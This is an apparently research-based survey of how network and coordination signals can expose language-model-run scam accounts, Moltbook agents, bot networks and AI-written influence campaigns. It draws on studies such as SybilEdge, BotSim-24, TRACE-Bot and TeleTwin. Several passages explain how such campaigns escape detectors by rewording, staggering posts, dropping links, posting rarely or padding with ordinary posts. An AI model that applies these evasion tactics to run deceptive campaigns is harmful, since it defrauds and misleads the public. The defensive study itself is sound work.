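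It isn't clear that a model would raise the reply rate from 5% to 40%. OpenAI judged that AI-written content was not decisive by itself in the operations it described in February 2026. In Date Bait, the targeted ads seem to have mattered more. The stronger reason to expect high reciprocity is that scammers drop people who don't answer. Suppose a service calculates reciprocity over the past week only, and an account in the example finished sending its opening messages a month ago. The account's current contacts are all people who replied, so its reciprocity is close to 1 whether 5% or 40% of people replied at first.

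Gomes and colleagues proposed an e-mail filter that trusts anyone the user has already answered. This signal is useful, but if users answer a scammer, the filter would relax its checks just as they start to trust the scammer.

The unanswered opening messages are still informative. In the 40% case, 60,000 people ignored a first message from someone they didn't know, and each account wrote first to all 50 of its contacts. To use this pattern, the service must log the opening messages and who wrote first. An operation that attracts victims through ads, as Date Bait did, doesn't produce this pattern, because the victims make the first contact.

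### Clustering

Old spam had low clustering because people on a spammer's list rarely knew each other. A persuasive model doesn't change that.

Choosing targets with something in common doesn't necessarily raise clustering. An earlier network that OpenAI exposed often approached American men in their forties who worked in medicine, by replying to their posts about golf. Few of these men are likely to message each other. Boykin and Roychowdhury worried in 2004 that spammers would find out who a user's friends were and pose as part of that circle. Language models make that research easier, and a scam aimed at one congregation or one firm could have high clustering. None of the Cambodian networks that OpenAI reported in 2026 appears to have worked this way.

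Scammers can also create ties between accounts they already control. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a case in which scammers sent bulk text messages inviting Americans to WhatsApp groups. Anyone who joined saw about half a dozen accounts discussing investments. One posed as an expert and the others as investors. The scammers had translated the whole conversation from Chinese in a single block.

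Whether a staged group conversation hides the scam accounts depends on how a service turns group messages into edges. Suppose it draws an edge from each person who posts to every other member. If six scam accounts all post in a group with one silent target, everyone is connected to everyone else, so each scammer has a clustering coefficient of 1. With 10 silent targets the coefficient is 0.57, and with 100 it is 0.09. A service can avoid the problem by measuring clustering on one-to-one messages only. The staged conversation also connects the scam accounts to each other, so finding one could lead to the rest.

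### Timing

Bulk mail arrived at a steady rate day and night, and spammers seldom wrote to the same person twice in quick succession. A scam conversation has neither feature. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment was inactive at night, and its exchanges with a volunteer would have had the short gaps that Gomes and colleagues found in legitimate mail. The researchers designed these delays to seem human, so the experiment is weak evidence of how careful real scammers are. The disguises OpenAI observed were simpler, such as asking ChatGPT to remove dashes from its text.

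Spammers also tended to send each recipient about the same number of messages, which gave them a normalised entropy near 1. Suppose an account in the example sends 100 messages to everyone who replies and one message to everyone else. Its entropy is 0.79 if 20 people reply but only 0.48 if three do, because most of its messages then go to those three. The account with fewer replies therefore looks more like someone with a few close friends.

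The total workload is harder to disguise. A person who spends 15 minutes a day on each conversation can manage 48 of them in a twelve-hour shift. The single account with 40,000 conversations clearly isn't one person typing, though it might be an airline's booking assistant. Each account in the split operation has only twenty conversations, which would take a person five hours a day, so its workload doesn't show that it is automated. Gressel and colleagues note that workers in scam compounds already manage dozens of chats at once, and insiders described copying replies from prepared scripts, so even an account with dozens of chats isn't necessarily automated.

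### Shared victims

Spammers ended up in the same communities partly because they bought, harvested or guessed overlapping lists of addresses. Using a model to write better messages doesn't change who is on those lists. In the invented example there is no overlap, since each stranger hears from only one account. If the 2,000 accounts had instead picked their 50 recipients independently from the same 100,000 people, about 26,000 people would have heard from at least two of them. A typical account would share a recipient with about 49 other accounts.

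The best evidence that this kind of signal can survive good replies is SybilEdge, the algorithm that Breuer and colleagues tested on Facebook. It uses both the people a new account approaches and their responses. In terms of odds, its calculation is

$$\frac{P(\text{fake})}{P(\text{real})} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \prod_{j} \frac{r_j^{S}}{r_j^{B}} \cdot \frac{A_j^{S}}{A_j^{B}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of new accounts that are fake, and the product runs over every person $j$ who received a request. The first ratio compares how likely fake and real accounts are to choose $j$. The second compares how likely $j$ is to give the observed response (accept or reject) to a fake account and to a real one.

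Suppose that 5% of new accounts are fake, so the odds start at 1 to 19. An account sends requests to four people, each of whom fake accounts choose twice as often as real ones do. This multiplies the odds by 16 and raises the probability that the account is fake to 46%. If one of the four usually rejects 60% of fake accounts and 30% of real ones, a rejection from that person raises the probability to 63%. If all four accept everybody, their acceptances leave the probability at 46%.

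A scammer therefore gains nothing from the approval of people who trust everyone. This is a large improvement on reciprocity, which counts every reply equally. The difference matters especially for conversational scams, since scammers look for people who respond easily.

Breuer and colleagues trained SybilEdge on three months of friend requests and tested it on accounts that joined in the following week. For accounts that had sent more than 15 requests, it reached an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.80 when it used only the responses, so knowing whom the accounts targeted helped considerably. Many of the real accounts that SybilEdge wrongly rated as fake had sent a lot of unwanted requests.

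This evidence comes from friend requests, not messages, and from fake accounts that predate conversational models. The method also needs a large history of labelled accounts. Facebook had labels for most of its active users, but they came from its own classifiers, so a fake account that those classifiers missed would count as real. The scores also become reliable only after about 15 requests per account. If messages worked the same way, the 2,000 accounts in the example would have reached about 30,000 people by then.

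A model with good research tools might find victims whom no scammer has approached before. But scammers still want people with money who answer strangers, and some look for people who have already been scammed. OpenAI describes a Cambodian group that posed as law firms and offered to recover money that victims had lost to fraud.

Handovers create another kind of shared victim. Of the 145 insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed, 127 described routine transfers of victims between workers. If the opening account and the senior colleague's account are on the same service, both have edges to the victim. Suppose the service in the invented example has 10 million users and has already caught a tenth of the 2,000 opening accounts, and the operation passes 400 victims to four senior accounts. About 10 of each senior account's 100 contacts would be people the caught accounts had approached, compared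 with about 0.1 for an ordinary account with 100 contacts. Nobody seems to have tested this signal on real scams, and scammers can remove the link by moving the victim to another app before the handover.

### Sales, support and dating

Detection remains difficult because many honest accounts have the same shape. A salesperson writes to people who don't know each other and hears back from some of them, and a support desk has long conversations with customers who don't know each other either. On dating sites, nearly everyone behaves in ways that would be suspicious elsewhere. Huang, Stringhini and Yong (2015), in *Quit Playing Games With My Heart*, cite a finding that 78% of messages on such sites never receive a reply, so a scam account with a reciprocity of 0.40 would have a higher reciprocity than the typical honest user. *Automatically Dismantling Online Dating Fraud* (2019) adds that moving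 a conversation to another app is also normal on these sites.

The Chinese site that Huang and colleagues studied looked for scammers by measuring how many conversations an account started at once, how soon it sent its first message and what share of incoming messages it answered. Together with checks on photographs, text and internet addresses, these measures helped the site identify 510,503 confirmed scam accounts in eleven months. Human specialists reviewed the flagged accounts because the automatic systems made too many mistakes for the site to act on their results alone. Nearly three quarters of the confirmed accounts advertised escort services, which is much closer to ordinary spam than to a long romance scam.

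Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has a million accounts, of which 2,000 belong to scammers and 20,000 to salespeople, recruiters and support staff with similar patterns of contact. If it flags every account with 50 or more contacts who don't know each other, and only these two groups qualify, 9% of the flags are correct. If it also requires an unusual overlap with the targets of known scammers, and 80% of the scam accounts and 10% of the honest ones meet that test, it flags 1,600 scammers and 2,000 honest accounts, so 44% of the flags are correct. More than half of the flagged accounts would still be honest, which is why clustering is more useful for narrowing a search than for accusing anyone.

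The two groups may also differ in how long they keep their accounts. A firm has reason to keep its account, whereas one insider told Gressel and colleagues that scammers persuaded victims to delete their dating apps because the scammers' accounts would soon change. Their conversations may also end differently. According to OpenAI, the Date Bait scammers blocked victims on Telegram after taking as much money as they could. Support desks rarely block customers who have just paid, so a run of such blocks would be good evidence of fraud, although it would come too late for the people blocked.

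## Do accounts run by language models form human-looking networks?

Accounts run by language models form networks that resemble human ones in overall structure but not in detail. The largest body of public data comes from Moltbook, a social site for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions as well as write text. Its reply graph has short paths, a giant component and a few very popular accounts, as human networks do, but the agents rarely reply back to each other. Moltbook is an imperfect stand-in for mass outreach because the agents wrote to one another rather than to strangers. Tests of bot detectors are more relevant, but much of their data is simulated.

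### How Moltbook works

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents publish posts in topic communities, comment on posts and reply to comments. A person sets up each agent, which then uses the site through its programming interface. In the usual setup described in *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the agent runs on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on in the background. Once the owner installs the Moltbook add-on, the agent downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

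Most researchers treat a comment as a message and draw an edge from the agent that comments to the author of the post or comment it answers.

### Few agents answer

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) analysed the site's first three and a half days. The reply graph had 5,981 agents and 70,145 edges. Reciprocity across the whole network was 0.197, meaning about a fifth of the edges had a matching edge in the other direction. Some human online networks reach 0.3 to 0.7. Posts received their first comment after a median of 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments got no reply.

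In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) found a reciprocity of only 0.01 over the first twelve days. Part of the gap with Holtz's figure probably comes from the data, because Price and colleagues could collect only comments directly on posts, and at most 100 per post. If agent A comments on B's post and B replies underneath, Holtz's graph has an edge each way, but their graph has only A→B unless B also comments on one of A's posts.

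Over 40 days, Zerhoudi and colleagues found 18,855 two-way pairs among 1,151,825 edges, a reciprocity of 3.3%. They compare this with 22–60% on human platforms, but the 22% is the share of Twitter follows that are mutual, and following someone is different from replying to them.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) makes a fairer comparison, using comments on both platforms. It compares six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit began letting users create communities, and counts the patterns of who commented on whom among every three connected accounts. Cases where one account comments on two others and neither replies were much more common on Moltbook. Reddit had more two-way exchanges and more chains, in which one account comments on a second and the second comments on a third.

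*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) also reports little reciprocity as a central finding.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Accounts | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 27–31 January | 5,981 | 0.197 |
| Hou and Ji | Up to 2 February | 17,417 | Low |
| Price and colleagues | 28 January–8 February | 14,067 | 0.010 |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 120,852 | 0.033 |
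| Di Ciocco and colleagues | 28 January–31 July | 183,565 | Lower than on Reddit |

The low figures may have more to do with the checklist than with language models. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to study how agents responded when the site changed them. New rate limits changed the agents' behaviour at once, but they ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist. An operator who wants replies answered can presumably add that to the checklist too. In Gressel and colleagues' WhatsApp experiment, the model-run account kept up a conversation with each volunteer for a week.

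### High clustering, by one measure

Holtz calculated clustering in two ways. The mean of the agents' individual coefficients was 0.470, but the whole-network coefficient, based on the total number of triangles, was 0.043.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose 100 agents all comment on one popular agent, and each also exchanges comments with one partner among the 100. Each of the 100 has two contacts, who are also in contact with each other, so it scores 1. The popular agent scores about 0.01 because only 50 of the 4,950 pairs among its contacts are linked. The mean is 0.99, but the whole-network figure is 0.03. They differ because the mean gives every agent equal weight, while the whole-network figure depends mostly on the agents with the most contacts.

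Hou and Ji collected a larger graph, with 161,320 edges, on 2 February. They found higher clustering than in nearly all the human networks they compared it with, and higher than in networks they made by randomly rewiring Moltbook's edges while keeping each agent's numbers of incoming and outgoing edges. It isn't clear which kind of clustering they measured, because they call it an average but give the formula for whole-network clustering, which Holtz put at 0.043 two days earlier. In a sample of 5,000 agents, they also found fewer closed triangles than in the rewired networks, which is hard to reconcile with high clustering. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) describes the whole network's clustering as relatively low. The claim that Moltbook is highly clustered is therefore safest when it refers to the average of individual agents' clustering.

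A high mean clustering coefficient doesn't imply that the agents form groups of friends. Agents that read the same feed comment on the same popular authors, and if two of those authors have ever commented on each other, every agent that comments on both completes a triangle.

E-mail spam had low clustering, unlike the agents on Moltbook, so one fixed threshold can't catch both. A rule that flags accounts with clustering below 0.1 would catch many spammers but miss an agent with Moltbook's mean of 0.47. Flagging accounts above 0.4 would catch that agent, but it would also flag account Y from the worked example, which wrote to six colleagues and had a clustering coefficient of 0.6.

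### Popular agents and quiet ones

Degree assortativity measures whether accounts with many contacts tend to be linked to others with many contacts. It is the correlation between the numbers of contacts, $k_u$ and $k_v$, at the two ends of each edge, ignoring direction:

$$r_k = \text{corr}(k_u, k_v) \quad \text{over all edges } (u,v)$$

The score runs from −1 to 1. Account X and its six strangers score −1 because every edge joins an account with six contacts to an account with one. Account Y's group also scores below zero (about −0.55), so the measure works better for whole networks than for one sender and its contacts.

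In Holtz's data, Moltbook's assortativity was −0.210, meaning that busy agents mostly dealt with quiet ones. In human social networks, assortativity is often slightly positive. The median agent had replied to one other agent, but the mean was 11.7, so a few very active agents wrote a large share of the replies.

Hou and Ji also found negative assortativity, which they consider unusual for a human network when combined with high clustering. But negative assortativity alone can't identify machines, since Gomes and colleagues found it in legitimate mail as well as in spam once they counted outside addresses.

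### How far Moltbook carries over

The most important difference between Moltbook and mass outreach is who receives the messages. Moltbook agents comment publicly on each other's work and follow similar instructions. In a scam, the recipient is a person who never asked for contact. Reciprocity depends on whether that person chooses to answer, and Moltbook provides no evidence about that choice.

Moltbook accounts may not all have been agents acting on their own. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw that implied the site had weak or no checks on whether an agent or a person operated an account. They add that public data can't separate an agent's own choices from its owner's prompting. Hou and Ji regard the site as a hybrid of people and AI because people choose the agents' prompts and goals.

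Also, 46% of accounts in Price and colleagues' data posted or commented exactly once, so the network measures for those accounts provide little evidence of how a language model behaves over a long conversation.

The agents produced short paths and a giant component without human friendships. This result probably does carry over, since Holtz points out that many kinds of network have these features. A detector can't treat them as a sign that people are behind the accounts.

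### Bots among people

*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2024) identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write their posts. The accounts formed a dense cluster and replied to and reposted one another. Classifiers for generated text failed to distinguish them from human accounts, but their coordination made them detectable.

*BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) built a test set that mixes real people with simulated bots. The researchers collected a year of activity by 1,907 people in six news communities on Reddit. In a copy of those communities, GPT-4o-mini ran 1,000 invented accounts, which spread disinformation about subjects such as the war in Ukraine while discussing ordinary news. The researchers gave the bots realistic profiles and posting rates, and let the model choose which posts and comments to answer.

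The researchers tested 11 detection methods on this dataset, BotSim-24, and on older collections of Twitter bots. They retrained the methods on each collection, so a lower score on BotSim-24 means that its bots are harder to detect even for methods trained on them. The scores don't show how well a detector trained only on older bots would detect the new ones. The table gives the accuracy of three of the methods.

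| Evidence used (method) | Cresci-15, older bots | TwiBot-20, older bots | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only (Wei and Nguyen's method) | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| Profile and activity counts (AdaBoost) | 95.9% | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Graph with text and profiles (BotRGCN) | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The text method was less accurate than labeling every account human, which would be right about 66% of the time. The graph method was less accurate than it was on Cresci-15, but slightly more accurate than on TwiBot-20.

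Much of the graph method's success may come from how Qiao and colleagues built the data. They recorded the people's activity before the bots existed, so no person in BotSim-24 replies to a bot. A graph neural network can learn that accounts with no replies from people are bots, just as a lack of replies marked older spam accounts. To test this, the researchers reversed the direction of some edges, so that some people appeared to answer bots. Accuracy fell at first, then recovered when they reversed many more, probably because the reversed edges formed a new pattern. They expect graph methods to weaken as bots get better at drawing people into conversation, which conversational scams depend on.

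### Combining text and behaviour

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of evidence about an account but does not use a graph of its contacts. One part of the detector uses GPT-2, an older language model, to turn the words in the profile into numbers. Another uses measurements such as follower counts, the order of the account's posts, and scores from two detectors of AI-written text.

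The detector measures behaviour by turning the account's history into a string of letters (O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply) and compressing it. A bot that alternates between posting and replying produces OPOPOP, which compresses much more than a person's irregular mixture.

TRACE-Bot classified 98.5% of accounts correctly on Fox8-23 and 97.5% on BotSim-24. Fox8-23 pairs Yang and Menczer's 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older collections.

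These scores are weaker evidence for combining text and behaviour than they seem. When Wang and colleagues ran the detector on profile data alone, it scored 98.5% on Fox8-23 and 99.0% on BotSim-24, as good as the full system or better. On posting behaviour alone, it scored 88.2% and 55.0%. The bots in Fox8-23 came from a single botnet and the people from other collections, so their profiles could differ for reasons unrelated to language models, such as when the accounts were created. In BotSim-24, the researchers generated the bots' profiles themselves.

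The results also depend on how researchers set up the competing methods. Wang and colleagues tested three versions of BotRGCN on BotSim-24 and got 57% to 69%, far below the 89.9% that Qiao and colleagues reported. Another graph method, CACL, reached 97.0%, within half a point of TRACE-Bot.

Even 97.5% would be too low for a service to act on without other evidence. TRACE-Bot's published scores for BotSim-24 imply that it wrongly flagged about 4.5% of human accounts. If bots made up only 0.42% of accounts, as spammers did in Cohen and Hendler's e-mail logs, about one flag in twelve would be correct.

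### Networks that a designer chose

Simulated bot networks partly reflect their designers' choices. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) generated 45,745 accounts that posted about an invented song contest. The network was star-shaped with distinct clusters, much like the surroundings of a real political bot, but its density and average number of contacts matched neither those of real bots nor those of people. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the posts, but a fixed rule decided which accounts interacted, so the star shape is not evidence of how a language model would choose its contacts. Loosening the rule and adding some random contacts made the network look more like a real one, though its measurements still differed. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later found in a simulation that graph-based detectors were much weaker once the bots had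 human-like links.

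## Can coordination between accounts expose an AI-written influence campaign?

Coordination can expose an AI-written influence campaign if its accounts keep sharing something, such as a link, a posting time or a sentence. A careful operator can easily remove most of these traces. In a controlled test on Telegram data, detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronised posting each failed once a campaign stopped leaving the relevant trace. Comparing the meaning of posts worked against campaigns that posted often, but not against those that posted rarely. The operators of the networks that investigators have exposed on Telegram were much less careful. Coordination also doesn't prove deception, because activists and news channels act together too.

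### Audiences instead of recipients

An influence campaign tries to change what people think, or what they believe others think. Its accounts often post where an audience already gathers, such as the comments under news stories. Romanyshyn, Mikhalkov and colleagues (2026), in *Фабрика суспільної думки*, found that 42,000 bots wrote more than 8 million of 94 million comments on Ukrainian YouTube channels. Wackenreuther, Katzlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Manufactured debate*, found coordinated networks in the comment sections of European public broadcasters on Instagram and Facebook.

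The interaction graph is of little use here. On Telegram, the owner of a channel broadcasts posts to subscribers, who can often comment underneath. A comment in a channel with a million subscribers has no particular recipient, so the graph would link every commenter either to no one or to the same million people. Replies don't help much either. Kireev, Mykhno and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing and Detecting Propaganda-Spreading Accounts on Telegram*, found that comments from propaganda accounts drew 0.42 replies on average, compared with 0.43 for ordinary users' comments.

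Using many accounts for one purpose makes an operator vulnerable to detection. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) argues that group behaviour describes an operation better than the actions of any one account, since operators tune each bot to escape detection. A similarity network, which links accounts that behave alike, can capture this group behaviour.

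### From shared items to a similarity network

Most studies build the network in five steps:

1. Choose a trace, such as shared links, and record which accounts used which items.
2. Give rare items more weight than popular ones.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is.
4. Discard similarities that chance could explain.
5. Look for groups in which nearly everyone resembles everyone else.

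Suppose accounts A, B, C and D each share three links. All four share the same national news story, and A and B also share a page on an obscure website. Each of the other links appears only once.

A common weight for an item $j$ is its inverse document frequency. With $N$ accounts, of which $n_j$ used the item,

$$\text{idf}_j = \ln\left(1 + \frac{N}{n_j}\right)$$

The news story gets a weight of ln 2, or 0.69, the obscure page ln 3, or 1.10, and each unshared link ln 5, or 1.61. Each account then becomes a list of numbers, $x_a$, with one entry per link: the number of times the account shared it multiplied by its weight. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

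$$s_{ab} = \frac{x_a \cdot x_b}{\|x_a\| \, \|x_b\|}$$

For A and B, the numerator is 0.69² + 1.10², or 1.69, and the denominator is 4.28, so their similarity is 0.39. Every other pair shares only the news story and scores 0.08 or 0.10. Without the weights, A and B would score 0.67 and the other pairs 0.33, so the weighting increases the ratio between the scores from two to about four.

Chance can produce a match like this, even though it looks suspicious. If all twelve shares were dealt at random, three to each account, with the weights unchanged, A and B would come out at least as similar as they really were in 7% of deals. There are six pairs of accounts, so an average deal would contain 0.4 pairs this similar, and one match among four accounts is weak evidence. A and B would need to share many more obscure links before chance became a poor explanation.

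Larger networks also allow a test of whole groups. The density of a group is the share of possible links that exist. With $n$ accounts and $E$ links between them, it is

$$D = \frac{2E}{n(n-1)}$$

Two accounts may resemble each other by accident, but dozens are much less likely to. To find such groups, researchers often remove weak links between accounts and then keep the accounts with the highest eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for accounts linked to many other high-scoring accounts.

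### Comparing each pair with chance

A fixed similarity threshold is unfair to busy accounts, because two people who post all day about the same subject will share many popular items. *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior* (Silva, Pote and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the threshold with a version of the bag-dealing test. The method lists every use of an item by an account, then randomises which account used which item while preserving how active each account was and how popular each item was. To save computing time, the program draws items at random for representative accounts at each level of activity instead of reshuffling everything for every pair.

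For each pair, the program makes $B$ = 100,000 random draws and counts how many of them, $\beta_{ab}$, are at least as similar as the real accounts. The p-value is

$$p_{ab} = \frac{1 + \beta_{ab}}{1 + B}$$

A small p-value means that activity and popularity alone rarely produce so much overlap. In data from a Cuban information operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts with nearly the same hashtag similarity, about 0.74, but the less active pair had a p-value below 0.01 and the more active pair's was above 0.9. For two equally active accounts, the typical similarity by chance rose from about 0.2 at ten hashtag uses to over 0.9 at 500.

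The model also combines evidence from reposts, hashtags and links by calculating a p-value for each and multiplying them. If A and B had p-values of 0.07 for both links and hashtags, the product would be about 0.005. Multiplying these products across all of an account's partners gives the account's final score. The products are useful for ranking accounts but are not true probabilities, because the traces are not independent. For example, anyone who copies a press release copies its link and its hashtag together.

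Silva and colleagues tested this on nine Twitter operations that the platform had already identified, each with a control group of accounts that posted about related topics. The best variant had a mean AUC of 0.75, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Results varied widely between operations. The AUC was 1.0 for an operation from Venezuela, 0.97 for the Cuban one, and 0.60 and 0.34 for two from Iran. A score of 0.34 means that the control accounts usually looked more coordinated than the operation's accounts.

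The scores also leave out accounts with too little activity. To be ranked, an account needed at least ten posts with a given trace and ten different items, each used by at least ten accounts. About half of the 9,822 accounts in the operations did not qualify. A campaign with eight accounts and its own obscure website could escape detection because fewer than ten accounts would share its links. The model does not account for when accounts posted or what interested them, so football fans who share the same links can look coordinated.

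An AI-written campaign could give this method even less evidence. The method needs accounts to repost the same posts or use the same hashtags and links, but accounts that publish original posts written by a language model don't have to do any of these.

### Sixty-eight TikTok accounts, twice

Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok*, looked for coordination in 793,000 videos about the US presidential election, posted by 238,000 users in August and September 2024. They built a separate similarity network for each behavioral trace and month. The most productive trace was the use of the same hashtags in the same order.

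In August, the most central 2% of accounts in the network formed a group of 68, each linked to all the others. All 68 usernames began with the name of the same presidential candidate. The accounts often posted within five minutes of one another, and their videos carried an identical watermark. The operators used nine types of AI-generated voice in more than a third of the videos, perhaps to make the videos seem unrelated, but they did not vary the hashtags.

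September's network also contained a group of 68 accounts with a density of 0.98, meaning that about 2,230 of the 2,278 possible links between them existed. Their videos showed political footage on one half of the screen and unrelated clips, such as chocolate-making, on the other. Twenty-one of the accounts had usernames made up of "user" and a long number. A group's size depends on the cut-off as well as the campaign, because keeping the top 2% of a network largely fixes how many accounts remain.

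Other traces revealed different groups. Shared web domains led to 16 accounts in August and 33 in September that promoted a film about another candidate without using hashtags. Synchronised posting of similar videos revealed sellers of both Republican and Democratic merchandise, along with accounts that copied a stock-market channel. Commercial coordination also occurs outside TikTok. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examines 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X and is not limited to political events.

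Similar text did not reveal coordination on TikTok, though it might seem a natural sign of an AI-written campaign. The network linking users by what was said in their videos stayed dense however strictly the researchers pruned it, because thousands of users included the same clips from rallies and news programmes. Similar comments mostly came from strongly partisan people watching the same videos. In both cases, the users shared an interest or a source, and the researchers saw no sign that they were working together.

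Luceri and colleagues had no list of known campaigns to check against, so they judged each group by hand, using evidence such as matching usernames and reused videos. Their findings are convincing for those groups, but they couldn't measure how many campaigns they missed, and the most careful campaigns would be the hardest to find.

### Hiding known campaigns among real Telegram channels

In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) try to address the lack of ground truth. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels about the conflicts between Israel and Gaza and between Israel and Iran, covering March to August 2025. They then added campaigns written by a language model to this dataset, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. None of the generated text appeared on Telegram.

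A typical campaign had ten invented channels. Each borrowed the voice of a real channel and published ten ordinary posts a day about that day's news. Among these it placed four posts that pushed the campaign's story, such as a claim that a fictitious relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers varied several features:

- **Wording.** The channels copied one text, paraphrased it, paraphrased it in both English and Russian, or retold it in their own borrowed voices.
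- **Timing.** They posted within five minutes of each other or over six hours.
- **Links.** They included a common link or none.
- **Story.** It involved distinctive invented names or was a vague rumour.
- **Volume.** They pushed the story four times a day or once.

Some campaigns had five or twenty channels, and some ran during the war of June 2025, when real channels were busiest. The researchers generated each of the 20 designs three times.

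Five detectors then scored every channel. One looked for identical text within an hour, another for the same link within an hour, and a third for posts in the same two-minute periods more often than the channels' activity would predict. A fourth looked for similar wording within six hours. The fifth, the semantic detector, used a model trained on many languages to convert each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that a Russian post and its English translation get similar lists.

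The table gives the AUC of each detector for ten-channel campaigns. The last column shows how many of the semantic detector's ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign, on average. Unless otherwise noted, the channels posted the story four times a day without a link.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared links | Synchrony | Similar wording | Similar meaning | Campaign channels in top ten |
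|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied, synchronised | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, synchronised | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, staggered | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Paraphrased, staggered, with link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Two languages, staggered | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Own voices, staggered, vague story | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 9 |
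| Paraphrased, staggered, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Own voices, staggered, vague story, once a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

The detectors of identical text, shared links and synchronized posting each worked only while the campaign left the kind of trace they measure. An operator with a language model can reword the text, stagger the posts and drop the link with almost no effort. Several scores are below 0.5, probably because real news channels repeat each other's text and post at the same moments more often than the disguised campaign did.

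Similar wording held up better than the other simple traces, but its AUC fell to 0.63 for a paraphrased campaign of five channels. The semantic detector found every campaign that posted four times a day, including those in two languages. Its ranking is of little practical use against the quiet campaigns, even with an AUC of 0.94, because about twelve of the 195 real channels rank above a typical campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten.

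#### Why quiet campaigns escape

The detector's scoring formula explains the drop. For each pair of channels it counts the matching posts, $c_{ij}$, and divides by the geometric mean of the numbers of posts that the two channels wrote, $n_i$ and $n_j$:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest ties. Suppose a campaign channel's story posts always match those of the other campaign channels and nothing else matches. If four of its fourteen daily posts are story posts, each tie is 4/14 and the score is 1.43. If only one of eleven is, the score is 0.45. In a week of real data without any campaign, the median channel scored 0.14 and the top tenth scored above 0.44. A campaign channel with one story post a day would therefore score just inside the top tenth, among the real channels that most resemble each other.

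By the same arithmetic, a campaign that posts its story four times a day could hide by raising its ordinary posts from 10 to 45, which would cut its score to 0.41. That would work only if the extra posts were different enough not to match each other.

#### Who gets flagged by mistake

Antonakaki and Ioannidis also set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it flagged. For campaigns that posted four times a day, the semantic detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels. For the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice, it flagged 16.6% of real channels, or about four for every campaign channel it caught.

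These false alarms fell unevenly. The detector flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative takes on geopolitics, 29% of those that aggregate open-source intelligence, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The pattern depends on the detector, however. During the war, the similar-wording detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones.

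Both detectors flag channels whose posts resemble other channels' posts, without using political opinions. State-aligned outlets and aggregators often relay reports from the same agencies. The experiment counts every real channel as innocent, but a few may not be, since nobody knows whether some state-aligned channels coordinate.

The results probably overstate how well the detectors would work in one respect. The campaign channels had only two weeks of history, whereas a real operation might use old accounts with a genuine following. But the detectors did not use writing style, which could have helped. In a separate test, a simple classifier distinguished posts by the same language model, Qwen2.5-72B, from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96. Posts by newer models may be harder to recognise.

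#### When the background is also AI-written

The "twin" of the paper's title is a simulation of the same Telegram channels. Qwen2.5-72B played 100 of them, guided by each channel's posts from March to May, while 20 state-affiliated channels replayed their real messages. The simulated channels responded to the June war without being instructed to. Their daily volume of posts about the conflict correlated with the real volume at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the best statistical model. But on the first day of the war, that volume rose only 2.2-fold, compared with 10.6-fold in the real data.

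Every detector failed in this simulation. The semantic detector's AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.6 on a paraphrased campaign, and catching 80% of the campaign channels meant also flagging 62 to 72 of the 120 others. One cause was that the campaign channels published more ordinary posts than before, which diluted their story. The larger cause was that one model wrote all the simulated channels in reaction to the same news, so they resembled each other far too much. Their median score was 6.1, about 40 times that of the real channels.

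This is partly a flaw in the simulation, since a hundred real channels don't all use one model with one kind of prompt. But if more channels come to write their posts with similar models, innocent channels will look more alike and campaigns will be harder to pick out.

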